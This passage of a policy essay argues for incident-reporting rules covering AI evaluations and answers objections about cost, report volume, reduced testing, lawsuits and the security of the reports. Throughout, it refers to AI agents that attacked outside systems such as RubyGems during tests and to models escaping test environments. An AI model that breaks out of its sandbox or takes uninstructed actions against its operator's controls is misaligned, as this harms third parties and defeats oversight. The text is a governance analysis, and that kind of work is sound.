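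Reporting can still help with detection indirectly, because one company's report gives others a reason to search, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic in July. OpenAI did not report its agents' May attack on RubyGems, perhaps partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is uncertain, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. If OpenAI knew about the attack at the time, promptly reporting it and warning other developers could have started their searches about two months earlier.

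### Objections to the rules

**Small evaluators could not cope with the reporting duties.** Irregular could afford them. It raised $80 million in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026). A university group or a non-profit with ten staff would find them harder to meet, because somebody would have to be on call every weekend. If the burden drove such groups out, developers would rely even more on the few large firms, and a fault at one of them would affect more clients.

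At first, the rules require little of a small evaluator beyond stopping the test and sending a message. The developer has the main duty to report and usually has a security team that works at weekends. A small evaluator could also hire an outside incident-response firm. Critics quoted by CyberScoop already ask why developers use little-known non-profits for this work instead of established security companies. The evaluator's heaviest duty is to file a report directly, but this applies only if the developer fails to send a receipt.

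**The authority would receive too many reports.** Apollo Research compares the problem to a company defining a cyberattack, where too narrow a definition misses real attacks and too wide a definition wastes the security staff's time. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

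The definition in the federal guidance would be too broad for urgent reports. It covers any significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. That suits a company's internal records, but many such actions will happen inside a sealed test that is working properly. A 72-hour report should require a real or likely effect on an outsider, a leak of protected material, or a result that somebody has relied on and can no longer trust. Near misses that don't meet this threshold could go into a regular summary. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for similar reasons, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

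With that threshold, the number of urgent reports looks manageable. Anthropic's July review of more than 140,000 test runs found only three incidents. The number could rise sharply if the researchers who suspect thousands of escapes are right, though the authority could group reports that share a cause. Ten thousand harmless alerts would be a nuisance, but the authority ought to know about actual break-ins even if there are thousands.

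**Companies would test less.** This objection is difficult to dismiss, because an evaluator can avoid every duty in the table by refusing dangerous tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that the incidents had put outside testers under pressure by August. A developer might also move its riskiest tests in-house if only outsourced tests carried a duty to report.

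The same duties should therefore cover the developer's own tests and its training runs, where several of the year's incidents happened. Arnold and Llerena point out that if reporting depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. A law would also have to require a minimum amount of testing, as Amodei's outline would. Even then, evaluators might choose safer and less informative tests. Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. An evaluator that fears a public incident may test without that access, and its client may then underestimate what the model can do.

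Reports would be used in lawsuits. A rule that a report is not an admission of fault would protect the act of reporting, but the underlying facts should still be usable against the developer or the evaluator. A hacked company, for example, may have spent a great deal on repairs and has a fair claim to recover that money. Some companies will still expect staying silent to cost less, so the penalty for failing to report has to be more than a typical lawsuit would cost.

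A developer could also sue an evaluator for breach of confidence if the evaluator bypasses it to report a problem. The promise not to sue that Longpre and Appel propose would help, but a developer could refuse to make it. The ban on contracts that bar reports therefore also needs to protect evaluators from retaliation, at least when they had reasonable grounds for the report, although it can't make the developer hire them again.

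**The reports themselves would be dangerous.** A database of recent incidents would be an attractive target because it could tell an attacker which companies have unrepaired systems and how models got out of their test environments. METR suffered two attacks on its systems in 2026, and there is no reason to think a new government office would be safer.

The first report should therefore leave out working code, passwords and full transcripts. The companies would keep these and let investigators inspect them under terms agreed in advance, which is close to what Irregular has asked for. Arnold and Llerena want states to share incident information with federal agencies and allied governments, and sometimes with vulnerable companies. Sharing would make the reports more useful, but each additional copy would increase the risk of a leak. An authority could share the warning widely but withhold the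 victim's name and the method until the victim has made repairs.

### The costs that remain

Some burdens would remain after all of these adjustments. In the Irregular case, three of the deadlines would have fallen on a weekend, so the companies would have needed people on duty with the authority to stop tests and contact outsiders. Those people would also have needed practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures. A company could rehearse its notices to clients and outsiders in the same exercise.

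Some of those notices will cause needless worry. An owner may spend a weekend changing passwords before learning that a suspected break-in was a harmless visit to a website. Investigating longer before sending the first notice would avoid some of these false alarms, but it would also leave real victims exposed.

The authority would need money and technical staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a proposed requirement for government testing before a model's release would have real force only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up. With a staff of two, the reporting authority could collect first reports, but it could not check Irregular's client list or work out which developers had attacked the same company.

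The rules would mostly add paperwork for a company that already notifies its clients and the victims within a few days. They would help more when a company prefers to say nothing, or when two companies each assume the other has made the report. Nobody knows how common those cases are, so it is hard to say how large an authority would be worth funding.
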